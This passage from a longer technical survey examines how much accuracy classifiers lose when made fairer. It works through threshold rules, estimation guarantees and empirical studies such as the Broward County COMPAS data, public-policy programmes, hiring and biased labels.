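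Accuracy on the Adult dataset depends heavily on the model. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.832 at a disparity of 0.003, averaged over 20 runs. In 2024, the same three researchers reported 0.791 at a disparity of 0.008 in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, averaged over 1,000 runs of a refined version of the method. There, relaxing the disparity limit from 0 to 0.14 raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, less than half the gap between the two papers. That gap can only come from the choice of features, model and data preparation.

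In the 2022 paper's timings, FairBayes took 67 seconds to produce 50 points of the frontier on the Adult dataset. A method that trains a network with a fairness penalty, using a smoothed estimate of the disparity, took 1,415 seconds for 10 points, about 100 times as long per point.

### Estimating the best possible curve from soft labels

An analyst may want to estimate the frontier, as a benchmark for other people's classifiers, without building a classifier. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* gives an estimator that requires no model training and uses only each person's group and *soft label* (their class probability).

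The analyst fixes λ and splits the people into two samples. The analyst uses the first sample to estimate each group's share of the population or, under equal opportunity, the share of the population that is in each group and has a positive label. These shares and λ determine the thresholds. The analyst then uses the second sample to estimate the error and the disparity, replacing η with the soft labels in the usual formulas. For example, if a group's soft labels are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the estimated true-positive rate is 2.2/2.8, or 79%.

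Soft labels reduce the noise in estimates of a rule's error. In the employer's population, the most accurate rule has an error of 22%. Its error on a single applicant, recorded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.41, while the probability that it is wrong, which soft labels give, has a standard deviation of 0.13. An analyst with soft labels therefore needs about a tenth as many people as one with ordinary labels to estimate the error equally well.

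The paper proves that the estimates of the thresholds, the error and the disparity converge to the true values, and bounds the number of people needed. The bounds grow with λ² and are large for small groups. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the analyst wants the threshold within 0.02 of its true value with 95% confidence. Under demographic parity, the bound is 219 people if the group is half the population and about 137,000 if it is a tenth. These are worst-case bounds, and a direct calculation with the normal approximation gives about 5,400 people when the group is a tenth of the population.

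These guarantees hold for a λ fixed in advance. The proofs don't cover the paper's own algorithm, which uses bisection to choose each λ based on the estimated disparity. The paper suggests fixing a grid of values beforehand. With 20 values and 95% confidence for the whole curve, each point needs 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound by about 70%. According to the paper, a guarantee covering all λ at once should also be provable, because the rules form a simple one-parameter family. An analyst who needs the error at a particular limit, rather than a particular λ, can measure the chosen rule on a third sample.

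The authors compared their curve with those of four other methods on three kinds of data, averaging over five runs:

- The first is simulated data with 100 normally distributed features, where a formula gives the soft labels.
- The second is CIFAR-10H, a set of images that about 50 extra people each labelled. The soft label is the share of annotators who chose a class. The authors merged the ten classes into two, such as animals and artefacts, to make a yes-or-no label, and used another such division as the "group".
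- The third is Adult, where a logistic regression supplied noisy soft labels.

The estimated curve had lower error than every other method's curve, except under demographic parity, where one method's curve was lower in almost all cases. That method optimises its own lower bound, which is not guaranteed to equal the frontier.

A curve that lies below its rivals is good evidence that the estimate is right on the simulated data, where the soft labels are exact. It is weak evidence on Adult, because overconfident scores would also put the curve below all its rivals. If a model gives people a score of 0.9 when only 80% of them have positive labels, the estimated error for them is 10%, but every real classifier that accepts them has an error of 20%. CIFAR-10H has a milder form of this problem. For an image whose true probability is 0.5, the minority share among 50 annotators averages 0.44, so the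 estimated error is too low. Shares of 50 votes also produce many ties, which the theory assumes do not occur.

### Changing the limit after training

A company may have to tighten its disparity limit after it has deployed a model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (June 2026) compares how long different methods take to do this. On Adult, training a network took 75 seconds with FairBayes, and finding new thresholds on held-out data took 0.016 seconds. Two methods that build the trade-off into training needed another 102 and 115 seconds for each new setting.

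The paper also changes how the network learns its features. Raising the disparity limit above zero changes the decisions for people whose class probability η lies between the zero-disparity threshold and the new one, and each changed decision avoids |2η − 1| mistakes on average. The gain in accuracy is larger if these probabilities are close to the zero-disparity threshold, the end of the range farthest from 1/2. The method therefore adds a training term that pulls scores towards that threshold, then finds λ exactly as FairBayes does.

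Transforming the features can't produce a rule below the true frontier of the original features, because any rule on the transformed features is also a rule on the originals. The transformation can only help a limited network come closer to that frontier. In five runs on each dataset, it clearly helped on a set of celebrity photographs, but on Adult the improvement was smaller than the run-to-run variation. The transformation also raised the training time on Adult from 75 to 107 seconds.

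### Guaranteeing the limit with a finite sample

If the analyst sets λ so that the disparity in the tuning sample is exactly 0.05, the disparity in the population will exceed 0.05 about half the time. Hou and Zhang guard against this by tuning to a stricter limit, δ − ε. They choose ε so that, with a probability the analyst picks, such as 95%, the disparities in the tuning sample and the population differ by at most ε for every λ at once. The guarantee holds for any population and any scores that weren't fitted on the tuning sample, although poor scores make the rule less accurate.

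The size of the margin decides whether the guarantee is useful. For demographic parity, Hou and Zhang's formula adds two terms for each group, where n is the number of people from the group in the tuning sample and α is the allowed probability of failure:

72 × √(2 log(4e²)/n) + √(log(4/α)/(2n))

With 10,000 people in a group, the term with the factor 72 is 1.87, which is larger than any possible disparity. Hou and Zhang explain that they didn't look for the smallest margin and that their point is how it shrinks with n. When the rule sees the group, the analyst can drop that term. Each group then has a simple cutoff on its score, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about how far a sample's distribution can stray from the population's, gives the other term for all cutoffs at once. With α = 0.05, the margins are:

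| People in each group of the tuning sample | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 and 9,000 | 0.062 |
| 200 and 1,800 | 0.140 |

A sample of 1,000 people from the smaller group is too small to certify a limit of 0.05 with this method. Under equal opportunity, n counts only people with a positive label, so the margins are even wider.

Tuning to a stricter limit costs accuracy, and the multiplier is the price. Hou and Zhang prove that the error exceeds the lowest possible error at the limit by at most a constant times

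|λ|ε + (error in η)^(1+γ) + (|λ| × error in w)^(1+γ)

where the errors in η and w are the largest mistakes in the estimated class probabilities and disparity weights, and γ is larger when fewer people are near the threshold. For the employer with λ = 0.12, a margin of 0.03 adds 0.36 points of error. For a group-blind institution with a limit of 0.01 and a multiplier of 20, a margin of only 0.005 adds 10 points. The bound requires the limit to be at least about twice the margin, and it doesn't apply when the unconstrained rule's disparity is very close to the limit.

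The search is also harder for group-blind rules. A person whose features barely predict their group has a weight close to zero, and a small estimation error can flip its sign. The disparity may then rise with λ at some values, and bisection can stop in the wrong place. Hou and Zhang suggest a grid search for this case, although bisection worked well in their experiments.

### How fast the extra error can shrink

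More data reduces the extra error from estimation, and a *minimax* result gives the fastest rate of reduction that any method can guarantee for the hardest population of a given kind. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* derives such a rate for group-aware rules. A rule that exceeds the disparity limit δ can have a lower error than the best rule that obeys it, so the paper measures a rule by its extra error plus λ × (disparity − δ). Hou and Zhang object that this measure is always smaller than the extra error of rules that meet the limit, so it may understate the difficulty.

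When fairness requires moving the thresholds and no ties occur at them, the smallest extra error that a method can guarantee from n records is of the order

n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ))

d is the number of features, and β measures how smoothly the class probability changes with them. The term with d comes from estimating the class probabilities, and the other from locating the thresholds.

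If class probabilities have an ordinary smooth density near the thresholds, γ is 1. With ten features and β = 1, the class-probability term then shrinks like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The threshold term shrinks like 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. The fairness requirement slows learning only when γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β), which is 6 here. When γ is that large, almost nobody is near the thresholds, so the disparity barely changes with λ and the right λ is hard to find. In most applications, the analyst should therefore focus on estimating the class probabilities rather than the thresholds.

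### Miscalibrated scores, small samples and tuning on the test set

Inaccurate scores can make a rule less accurate than it needs to be, even when it meets its disparity limit. Suppose the employer's model gives a score of 0.25 to the people in group 0 whose true class probability is 0.4. Accepting them then appears to add 0.20 of error per unit of disparity removed, when it actually adds 0.08. For a limit of 0.10, the plug-in rule therefore starts by refusing all 180 people in group 1's 0.6 band, which adds 0.12 per unit, and then accepts 40 people from group 0. The rule meets the limit, but its error is 26.4% when it could have been 25.2%. An analyst who used the scores to estimate the smallest increase in error at that limit would get 5.6 points, while the true figure is 3.2.

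If the analyst tunes λ on the test set, the reported disparity always matches the limit, so the match doesn't show whether the classifier meets the limit for new people. With the test sample from the simulation above, a reported disparity of 0.05 is compatible with a true disparity between 0.02 and 0.08. Using test data to choose the best of several models also makes the whole curve too low. Suppose an analyst trains 20 models with a true error of 20%, measures each on its own test sample of 5,000 people, and plots the best one. Its measured error will be about one point too low on average, which is as large as the accuracy lost to fairness in many cases. If the models share one test sample, the bias is smaller because their measured errors are correlated, but it doesn't vanish.

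Small groups limit how precisely any method can measure disparities. If the test sample has 200 people from a minority, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate is about ±7 points. Equal opportunity compares only people with positive labels, so at a base rate of 20% just 40 of the 200 count, and the interval widens to about ±15 points. Having many small groups inflates the measured disparity, because the analyst reports the largest gap among them. If a rule accepts exactly half of each of ten groups in the population, the gap between the highest and lowest rates measured in samples of 200 per group will average 11 points.

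### Penalties on surrogates and restricted models

A common alternative to the plug-in rule is to add the fairness penalty to the training objective. The error and the acceptance rates jump as the model's parameters change, so gradient methods can't minimise the error or the disparity directly. Developers therefore use smooth *surrogates*, such as log loss for the error and the difference in average scores between groups for the disparity.

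A surrogate penalty can be zero while the disparity is large. Suppose 60% of group 1 has a score of 0.6 and the rest has 0.1, while everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.4. Both groups have an average score of 0.4, so the surrogate penalty is zero. But with a threshold of 1/2, the rule accepts 60% of group 1 and nobody in group 0. The weight on a surrogate penalty also differs from the multiplier λ, because it trades log loss against score differences, while λ trades mistakes against differences in acceptance rates.

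In the 2024 experiments of Zeng and colleagues, the comparison method trained with a fairness penalty lost accuracy suddenly as its disparity approached zero. They suspect the cause is the function it uses in place of the disparity's absolute value, which isn't smooth at zero. Training against an adversary that predicts the group never came close to zero disparity, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

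Restricted models cause a different problem. The frontier is convex when the analyst may use any rule, including lotteries, but a limited set of rules needn't have a convex frontier. Suppose a lender's software can produce only three rules:

| Rule | Error | Disparity | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.10 | Total at λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.40 | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
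| B | 24% | 0.15 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.270 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Rule A has the lowest total for λ below 0.125, and rule C has the lowest above it. Rule B never has the lowest total, so a sweep of λ misses it however fine the grid. With a disparity limit of 0.20, a lender who relies on the sweep would choose C, although B has a lower error and meets the limit. If randomizing is acceptable, tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between A and C gives a disparity of 0.20 and an error of 22.5%, which is lower than the error of B or C.

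Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) build such lotteries in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* by reducing fair classification to a series of ordinary training problems with weighted mistakes, which standard software can solve. For example, with two groups of equal size, demographic parity and λ = 0.15, accepting anyone from group 1 adds 0.3 to the objective, and accepting anyone from group 0 subtracts 0.3. A wrong acceptance in group 1 therefore has a weight of 1.3 and a wrong refusal has a weight of 0.7, while in group 0 the weights are reversed. The method trains a classifier with these weights, checks its disparity, raises the multiplier on any limit that the classifiers so far violate, and trains again. The final rule picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. If the software solves each weighted problem well, the result is close to the best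 lottery over the classifiers that the model can represent.

The weights 1.3 and 0.7 give thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35, the same as the plug-in rule's at λ = 0.15. If the model has the right form, training with weights should therefore give nearly the same rule as adjusting thresholds. In the simulation by Zeng and colleagues, a weighted training method and a method that resampled the training data both had accuracies within 0.001 of the plug-in rule's at every limit.

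Retraining can be worthwhile when the model is too simple to fit the class probabilities everywhere, because the weights make training favour accuracy near the thresholds that matter for the chosen limit. Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2017 that, under equalised odds, adjusting a trained model afterwards can be worse than training with the constraint. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* suggests that other criteria probably have the same problem. An analyst with a ten-coefficient points system should therefore treat the plug-in curve as an upper estimate of the error and compare a few of its points with retrained models.

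## Costs measured on real decisions

The lender and the employer are invented, so their losses of 6 and 4.4 points don't show how much accuracy a classifier usually loses when it is made fairer. Researchers have applied group thresholds, and methods meant to improve on them, to records of real decisions. Their estimates range from no measurable loss to about 16 points.

### Pretrial release in Broward County

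Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, using records that the news organisation ProPublica compiled. Each defendant had a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The label was positive if police arrested the defendant for a violent crime within two years. The researchers trained a logistic regression on every feature except race. Their model scored a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, against 73% for COMPAS.

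Every rule in the comparison detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. The rule that prevents the most violent crime detains the 30% with the highest risk, which means 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The researchers then chose thresholds that satisfy a fairness criterion exactly. They fitted the model and the thresholds on 70% of the records, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits. Besides demographic parity and predictive equality, they tested *conditional statistical parity*, which here requires equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions.

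| Criterion | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

The detention rates explain the first figure. Rates of 40% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants average to 30% only if about 55% of defendants are black. To detain 30% of each group, a court must release another 10% of black defendants and detain another 12% of white defendants. Each change affects about 5.5% of all defendants, or 18% of the number detained, which is close to the reported 17%.

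The second figure depends on how much riskier the newly released people are than the people detained in their place. Releasing 5.1% of all defendants and detaining an equal number in their place raises violent crime by 9% among the 70% who go free. The average difference in risk must therefore be about 0.09 × 0.70/0.051, or 1.2 times the average risk among people whom the safest rule releases. Conditional statistical parity raises violent crime less because it lets detention rates differ when the groups' conviction records differ. If every feature counted as a legitimate reason for a difference, the criterion would not constrain the court.

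A later analysis of the COMPAS data found a much larger loss. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, trained a series of models and compared the most accurate one with one that had nearly equal selection rates. Accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else, which they attribute to the outcome variable and not to fairness. But the fairer model also labelled 277 more people as high risk. Measured against later reoffending, false negatives fell from 90 to 3 and false positives rose from 231 to 421. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed, so their figures come closer to the loss from equal rates alone.

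### Programmes with a fixed budget

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy from improving fairness in four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or cases. They had worked with government agencies on three of them. For the fourth, they used public data and assumed a programme of a plausible size.

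| Programme | Event to predict | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | a jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | a violation within a year | 500 | 43% | higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for students, El Salvador | not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
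| Help with classroom funding requests, DonorsChoose | not reaching the funding goal in four months | 1,000 | 24% | poorer schools and others |

They measured accuracy by *precision*, the share of selected cases whose label is positive, and disparity by the ratio of the groups' *recall*, or true-positive rate. A ratio of one means equal opportunity. They argued that when a programme offers help, the unfairness to avoid is missing a larger share of the people who need it in one group than in another.

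To equalise recall across groups, they sorted each group by score and calculated, for each person, the recall the group would reach if the programme selected everyone down to that person. They then filled the places in order of that recall, lowest first. They set the number of places for each group using one period's data and tested that allocation on a later period, as an agency would have to do.

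Before the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people in the mental health programme, and the disparity among students was as large as 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. The p-values for the changes in precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, but with only five to ten test periods per programme, the tests could easily miss a real difference. The small size of the changes is therefore better evidence than the p-values that precision was little affected.

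The researchers also looked for conditions in which the loss would appear. In the mental health programme, they adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by 0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Varying the number of places made no visible difference to the loss. Choosing a separate best model for each group did not help either, and it equalised recall less reliably when a group was small, probably because a model that looks best on a few hundred people often does so by luck.

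The researchers trained a model to have equal false-negative rates and then selected its 500 highest scores. The disparity in recall was no smaller than with an unconstrained model, because training had equalised the rates at a different cutoff from the one that fills 500 places.

### How a budget and a different measure change the answer

When the number of places is fixed, each true positive a rule loses adds two mistakes, because the rule misses one person with a positive label and selects one with a negative label instead. Precision and recall therefore always fall together as error rises, but the same loss looks large in one measure and small in another.

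In Broward County, the safest rule releases 700 of every 1,000 defendants. Suppose that 10% of those released, or 70 people, would commit a violent crime. Demographic parity raises that number by 9%, or about six people. For El Salvador, suppose that precision falls by one percentage point, the most that Rodolfa and colleagues observed. The programme picks 10,000 students from about 300,000, of whom 75,000 will drop out. Precision is about twice the base rate, so about 5,000 of the students picked would have dropped out, and the programme misses the other 70,000. If precision falls by one point, it misses 100 more.

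| The same loss, counted as | Broward County, demographic parity | El Salvador, equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in positive cases missed | 9% | 0.14% |
| Fall in precision | 2.1 points | 1 point |
| Extra mistakes per 1,000 people | 12.6 | 0.7 |

Broward County's loss is more than 60 times El Salvador's in the first row but only twice as large in the second, so much of the contrast between the two studies comes from the unit. Most of the rest comes from the size of the list, because a programme that selects 3% of people can change few decisions per 1,000. In Broward County, the first row may still matter most to the people involved, because each extra case is a violent crime.

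Measuring disparity as a ratio adds to the effect, because when a programme selects few people, the ratio can be large even though the gap is small. If recall is 10% in one group and 4% in the other, the ratio is 2.5, but reallocating a few places between the groups closes the gap.

A budget also changes which people are near the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that choosing the best rule with a fixed number of detainees is equivalent to choosing a cost c for each detention. A programme with k places therefore sets its threshold at the class probability that fills them, and the loss depends on how many people are near that cutoff, not near 1/2. Each extra place for one group takes a place from the other, so the loss from a swap is the difference between the two people's class probabilities. The first swaps cause almost no loss if both groups have many people just above and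 just below the cutoff.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists have this property because the cutoff is high and positive cases are common on both sides of it. They expect larger losses with longer lists and in groups whose outcomes the features predict badly. Their test of list length doesn't confirm the expectation about longer lists, since the adjustment left precision essentially unchanged at every length they tried.

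A budget doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose the employer can interview only 320 people. The most accurate choice is to interview everybody with a class probability of 0.9, which gives a precision of 90% and reaches 60% of the good applicants in group 1 and 47% in group 0. Equalizing recall requires replacing about 25 people at 0.9 in group 1 with people at 0.4 in group 0, because group 0 has nobody in between. Precision then falls to 86%, a drop about four times the largest change that Rodolfa and colleagues observed.

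### Comparing methods on an equal footing

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how close a method comes to the frontier. In hundreds of papers, researchers have proposed methods that they claim achieve better trade-offs than *postprocessing*, which means training a model without any fairness requirement and then setting a threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors have distorted many of these comparisons.

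The first error is comparing methods at different levels of disparity. Researchers usually require exact equality when they apply postprocessing, while most other methods leave some disparity, which makes higher accuracy easier to reach. The second error is starting from different models. A method that trains a better model will seem to achieve fairness more effectively, even if its handling of fairness is not the reason.

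Suppose a new method has 79% accuracy at a disparity of 0.05, and postprocessing an older model gives 77% at a disparity of zero. To make them comparable, Cruz and Hardt *unprocess* the new method's model, which means choosing new group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible without regard to fairness. If its accuracy rises to 83% and the older model's only to 81%, the new method produces better scores. Postprocessing those scores to a disparity of 0.05 then shows whether the result is as accurate as the new method's 79%.

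They ran this comparison on American survey data under equalised odds, measuring disparity as the largest gap between any two groups in either the true or false positive rate. Five datasets came from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each and tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. A sixth, with 49,075 people, came from a survey of medical spending. They paired four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, for 20 combinations including the models without any fairness method, and tried 50 random settings of each combination on each dataset. With a second set of runs on only two racial groups, they trained 11,000 models in total.

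On every dataset, postprocessing the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing to each level of disparity gave a curve at least as good as every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. On three of the five census datasets, that model came from a fairness method, so the curve relied on the method's scores. Thresholds on those scores still did at least as well as the method's own decisions. Postprocessing was also much faster, since the training method that builds lotteries took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

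A reported gain over thresholding is therefore weak evidence unless the comparison uses the same scores and the same level of disparity. The result also supports the plug-in procedure for an institution estimating how much accuracy it would lose by making its own decisions fairer, provided the procedure starts from the most accurate model available.

Cruz and Hardt tested only one fairness criterion, and only on tables of survey answers, where standard models probably come close to the true class probabilities. They did not test images or text. Their confidence intervals on the medical survey are wide. None of their 11,000 models behaved like the examples Woodworth and colleagues constructed, where postprocessing is not the best method.

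### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Postprocessing can still greatly reduce accuracy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports accuracy losses on five datasets. On FairGround, postprocessing removed 96% to 97% of the disparity in acceptance rates for each of three kinds of model. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 14.8, but a random forest lost only 1.0. The losses ranged from 7.1 to 13.3 points on data about medical spending and were at most 3.5 points on COMPAS and census data.

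Fairness alone probably does not account for all of the larger accuracy losses. The paper notes that these figures include a change in the objective of the decision, and a procedure that aims at something other than overall accuracy will usually lower accuracy even without a fairness requirement. The loss that fairness requires is at most the smaller group's share times the disparity removed. With two groups, the smaller share is at most half, so fairness can require a loss of 15.9 points only if the original disparity was at least 0.32.

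In health care, *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* compares ordinary and adjusted models on two hospital datasets. The adjusted models' probability of ranking a random admitted patient above a random other patient stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary model's. This measure covers all possible cutoffs, so it can miss a loss at the cutoff a hospital uses. Balancing false-negative rates in one of the datasets lowered average precision over all levels of recall from 0.67 to 0.64. The loss occurred at high cutoffs, where the model flags few patients, while precision was almost unchanged at cutoffs that caught more than half of the admissions. A programme with a tight budget uses those high cutoffs, so this result weighs against the idea that short lists can always be equalised with little loss of accuracy.

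Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, studied payments rather than yes-or-no decisions. Using data on 4.4 million people, they met fair spending targets for minority racial and ethnic groups without worsening the payment formula's overall fit.

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025), the largest recent study of hiring, covers both the classifier's shortlist and the hiring manager's choice from it. It used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies to simulate shortlists with equal numbers of men and women, followed by a hiring manager who applies one standard to everybody. Requiring equal numbers is stricter than demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. Where women are 31% of applicants, demographic parity would make them 31% of the shortlist,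 not 50%.

Women made up 41% of the finalists, and only 36% for engineering and technical jobs. To reach an equal shortlist, the algorithm must accept women with lower scores than the men it accepts. The more closely the manager's judgment matches the algorithm's, the more of those women the manager rejects. An employer that gives up accuracy for an equal shortlist may therefore get only about half of the gain in equality among finalists, and lose roughly twice as much accuracy per point gained.

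Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting people whom the manager might overlook but would still rate highly, and they report little loss in the quality of hires. The companies' records contain decisions but not job performance, so they cannot directly show how well the people in the simulated shortlists would have done the job.

Lending data has the same gap, because only loans that a bank made have a repayment record. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) links American mortgage applications to repayment records and describes the financial cost of its criterion, which concerns the effort applicants make, as modest. This estimate leaves out the refused applicants to whom a fairer rule might lend.

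*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) retrains a model many times to look for a version with less disparity. Disparity varied widely between versions, while accuracy usually varied by less than five percent between the best and the worst. The paper concludes that choosing the fairest version sacrifices little accuracy, though it warns that results may differ on lenders' own data. But a difference approaching five percent isn't negligible, since it is comparable to the 4.4 points of accuracy the employer loses under exact parity.

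### Why the figures differ

The cost of fairness is the number of changed decisions multiplied by the affected people's average distance from the threshold, and the studies differ in both. Demographic parity in Broward County changes about one decision in ten, because the safest rule detains black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants. El Salvador's programme selects one student in thirty, so even replacing the entire list would change fewer than 7% of decisions.

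The loss in accuracy also depends on which groups are compared. On the census income data, the most accurate model had a disparity of 0.38 across four racial groups but only 0.16 between the two largest. If the loss grows with the square of the disparity, as it roughly does in smooth populations, the choice of groups alone could change the loss about fivefold. On two of the other census datasets, the disparity between the two largest groups was below 0.01, so a study that used only those groups would find that fairness reduces accuracy very little.

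Correcting similar disparities can reduce accuracy by different amounts, depending on how far the people whose decisions change are from the threshold. In Broward County, the people whom the courts would have to swap differ considerably in risk. In the four public programmes, the people who gained and lost places must have had similar class probabilities on average, because otherwise precision would have fallen further.

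The remaining differences come from the methods. On FairGround, three models that used the same records removed almost the same share of disparity, but their losses ranged from 1 to 16 points. An institution that measured only the gradient boosting model could wrongly conclude that the loss from fairness is too large to accept. Before accepting a large estimate of the loss, an institution should apply group thresholds to its most accurate model, hold the number of acceptances fixed if its budget is fixed, and compare the result with a baseline that has the same objective.

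## Biased labels and other reasons to doubt the measured cost

A frontier gives the true cost of fairness only if the recorded labels are correct, error measures what the institution loses, and the fairness criterion measures what is unfair. If any of these assumptions fails, the measured cost can be too high or too low, and an apparent cost can even be a gain.

### When the records are wrong

The label is meant to record whether a person would do the job well, but the employer's records probably contain something like a manager's rating. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls such a stand-in a *proxy label*. *Label bias* means that the proxy depends on the group, as when people with the same ability get higher grades in one group than in the other.

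In the worked population, accepting group 0's 0.4 band cuts the disparity from 0.50 to 0.10 and raises the measured error from 22.0% to 25.2%. Suppose that managers gave a poor rating to a third of the people in this band who did well. The true class probability is then 0.6, because two thirds of 0.6 is 0.4. Measured against the truth, the rule that looked most accurate has an error of 25.2% and the fairer rule has an error of 22.0%, so accepting the band lowers the true error by 3.2 points. Exact parity has a true error of 23.2%, which is also lower than that of the rule that looked most accurate.

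The result depends on how many good performers the managers misjudged:

| Share of the band's true positives recorded as negatives | True class probability | True change in error from accepting the band |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | +3.2 points |
| 10% | 0.44 | +1.8 points |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 33% | 0.60 | −3.2 points |

Accepting a person with a recorded class probability η lowers the true error if the records miss more than a share 1 − 2η of the true positives among such people. That share is 20% for the 0.4 band and 80% for the 0.1 band. An analyst can report these break-even shares beside the frontier so that readers can judge whether mislabelling on that scale is plausible.

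Label bias can also make the measured cost too low. If managers had rated this band too generously and its true class probability was 0.3, accepting it would add 6.4 points of error, twice the measured figure.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that black defendants pose. Practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, as the Broward County study did, because they believe those arrests are less biased.

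Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem if the raters share a bias, so a soft label averaged over 50 people can be precise but wrong. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) notes that a larger crowd reduces random variation in crowdsourced labels, but that its effect on fairness is poorly understood when the errors are systematic.

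Some labels are missing, such as the repayment records of applicants whom a bank refused. This is the *selective labels* problem. A common correction divides each recorded outcome by the probability that the institution would have observed it. If a bank lent to 5% of a certain kind of applicant, each of those borrowers counts 20 times, so a few defaults can swing the estimate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the disparity. For gaps in qualification rates or accuracy, the true gap is at most the measured gap plus one error term for each group. With two groups, a measured gap below 0.05 and error terms below 0.025 each guarantee a true gap of at most 0.10.

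### When a fairness requirement recovers the true best rule

If the records are biased against one group, a fairness requirement may recover the rule that is most accurate on unbiased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved this for equal opportunity under strong assumptions. In its model, the best rule accepts the same share of each group, and a fraction e of true labels disagree with it, at random and equally often in each group. The groups therefore have equal base rates. The records describe group 1 correctly. For group 0, only a share β₊ of positives and β₋ of negatives appear in the data, and a fraction v of the positives that appear are labeled negative.

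The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity on these records. The bias removes or mislabels positives at random, so the share of recorded positives that the rule accepts stays the same. It is also the most accurate rule on the records that satisfies equal opportunity if

p₁(1 − 2e) + p₀[(1 − e)β₊(1 − 2v) − eβ₋] > 0

p₁(1 − 2e) + p₀[(1 − e)β₋ − eβ₊(1 − 2v)] > 0

The upper inequality means that, in the two groups combined, recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among the people the best rule accepts. The lower one means the reverse among the people it refuses. Accurate records for a large group 1 can therefore outweigh biased records for group 0. If group 0 is at most a third of the population, both inequalities hold for every e below 1/4, however severe the bias.

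Suppose an employer has 700 applicants in group 1 and 300 in group 0. In each group, half the applicants have a 0.8 probability of being positive and half have a 0.2 probability. The records wrongly label half of group 0's positives as negatives, so its recorded probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The most accurate rule on the records rejects all of group 0. Under equal opportunity, the employer accepts the better half of each group, which raises the recorded error from 21.5% to 24.5% but lowers the true error from 29% to 20%.

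Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong, because the best rule accepts group 0's mislabelled positives, which look like false positives in the records. Another remedy gives group 0's recorded positives extra weight until both groups have the same ratio of positives to negatives. This works when only records are missing or only labels are wrong, but it can fail when both happen. Suppose group 0 has 200 positives and 600 negatives, two thirds of the negatives are missing from the records, and half of the positives are mislabelled as negatives. The records then show 100 positives and 300 negatives, which is the correct ratio, so the method changes nothing.

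Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity. They are right when records are missing. If half of each group is positive, labels are perfectly predictable and half of group 0's positives are absent, the best rule accepts a third of group 0's records and half of group 1's. But when labels are wrong and nobody is missing, the errors don't affect acceptance rates, so the best rule satisfies demographic parity too. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give separate recovery conditions for demographic parity, and with nobody missing these reduce to the two inequalities above. (The example with missing positives also satisfies their conditions, so the conditions aren't sufficient when records are missing.)

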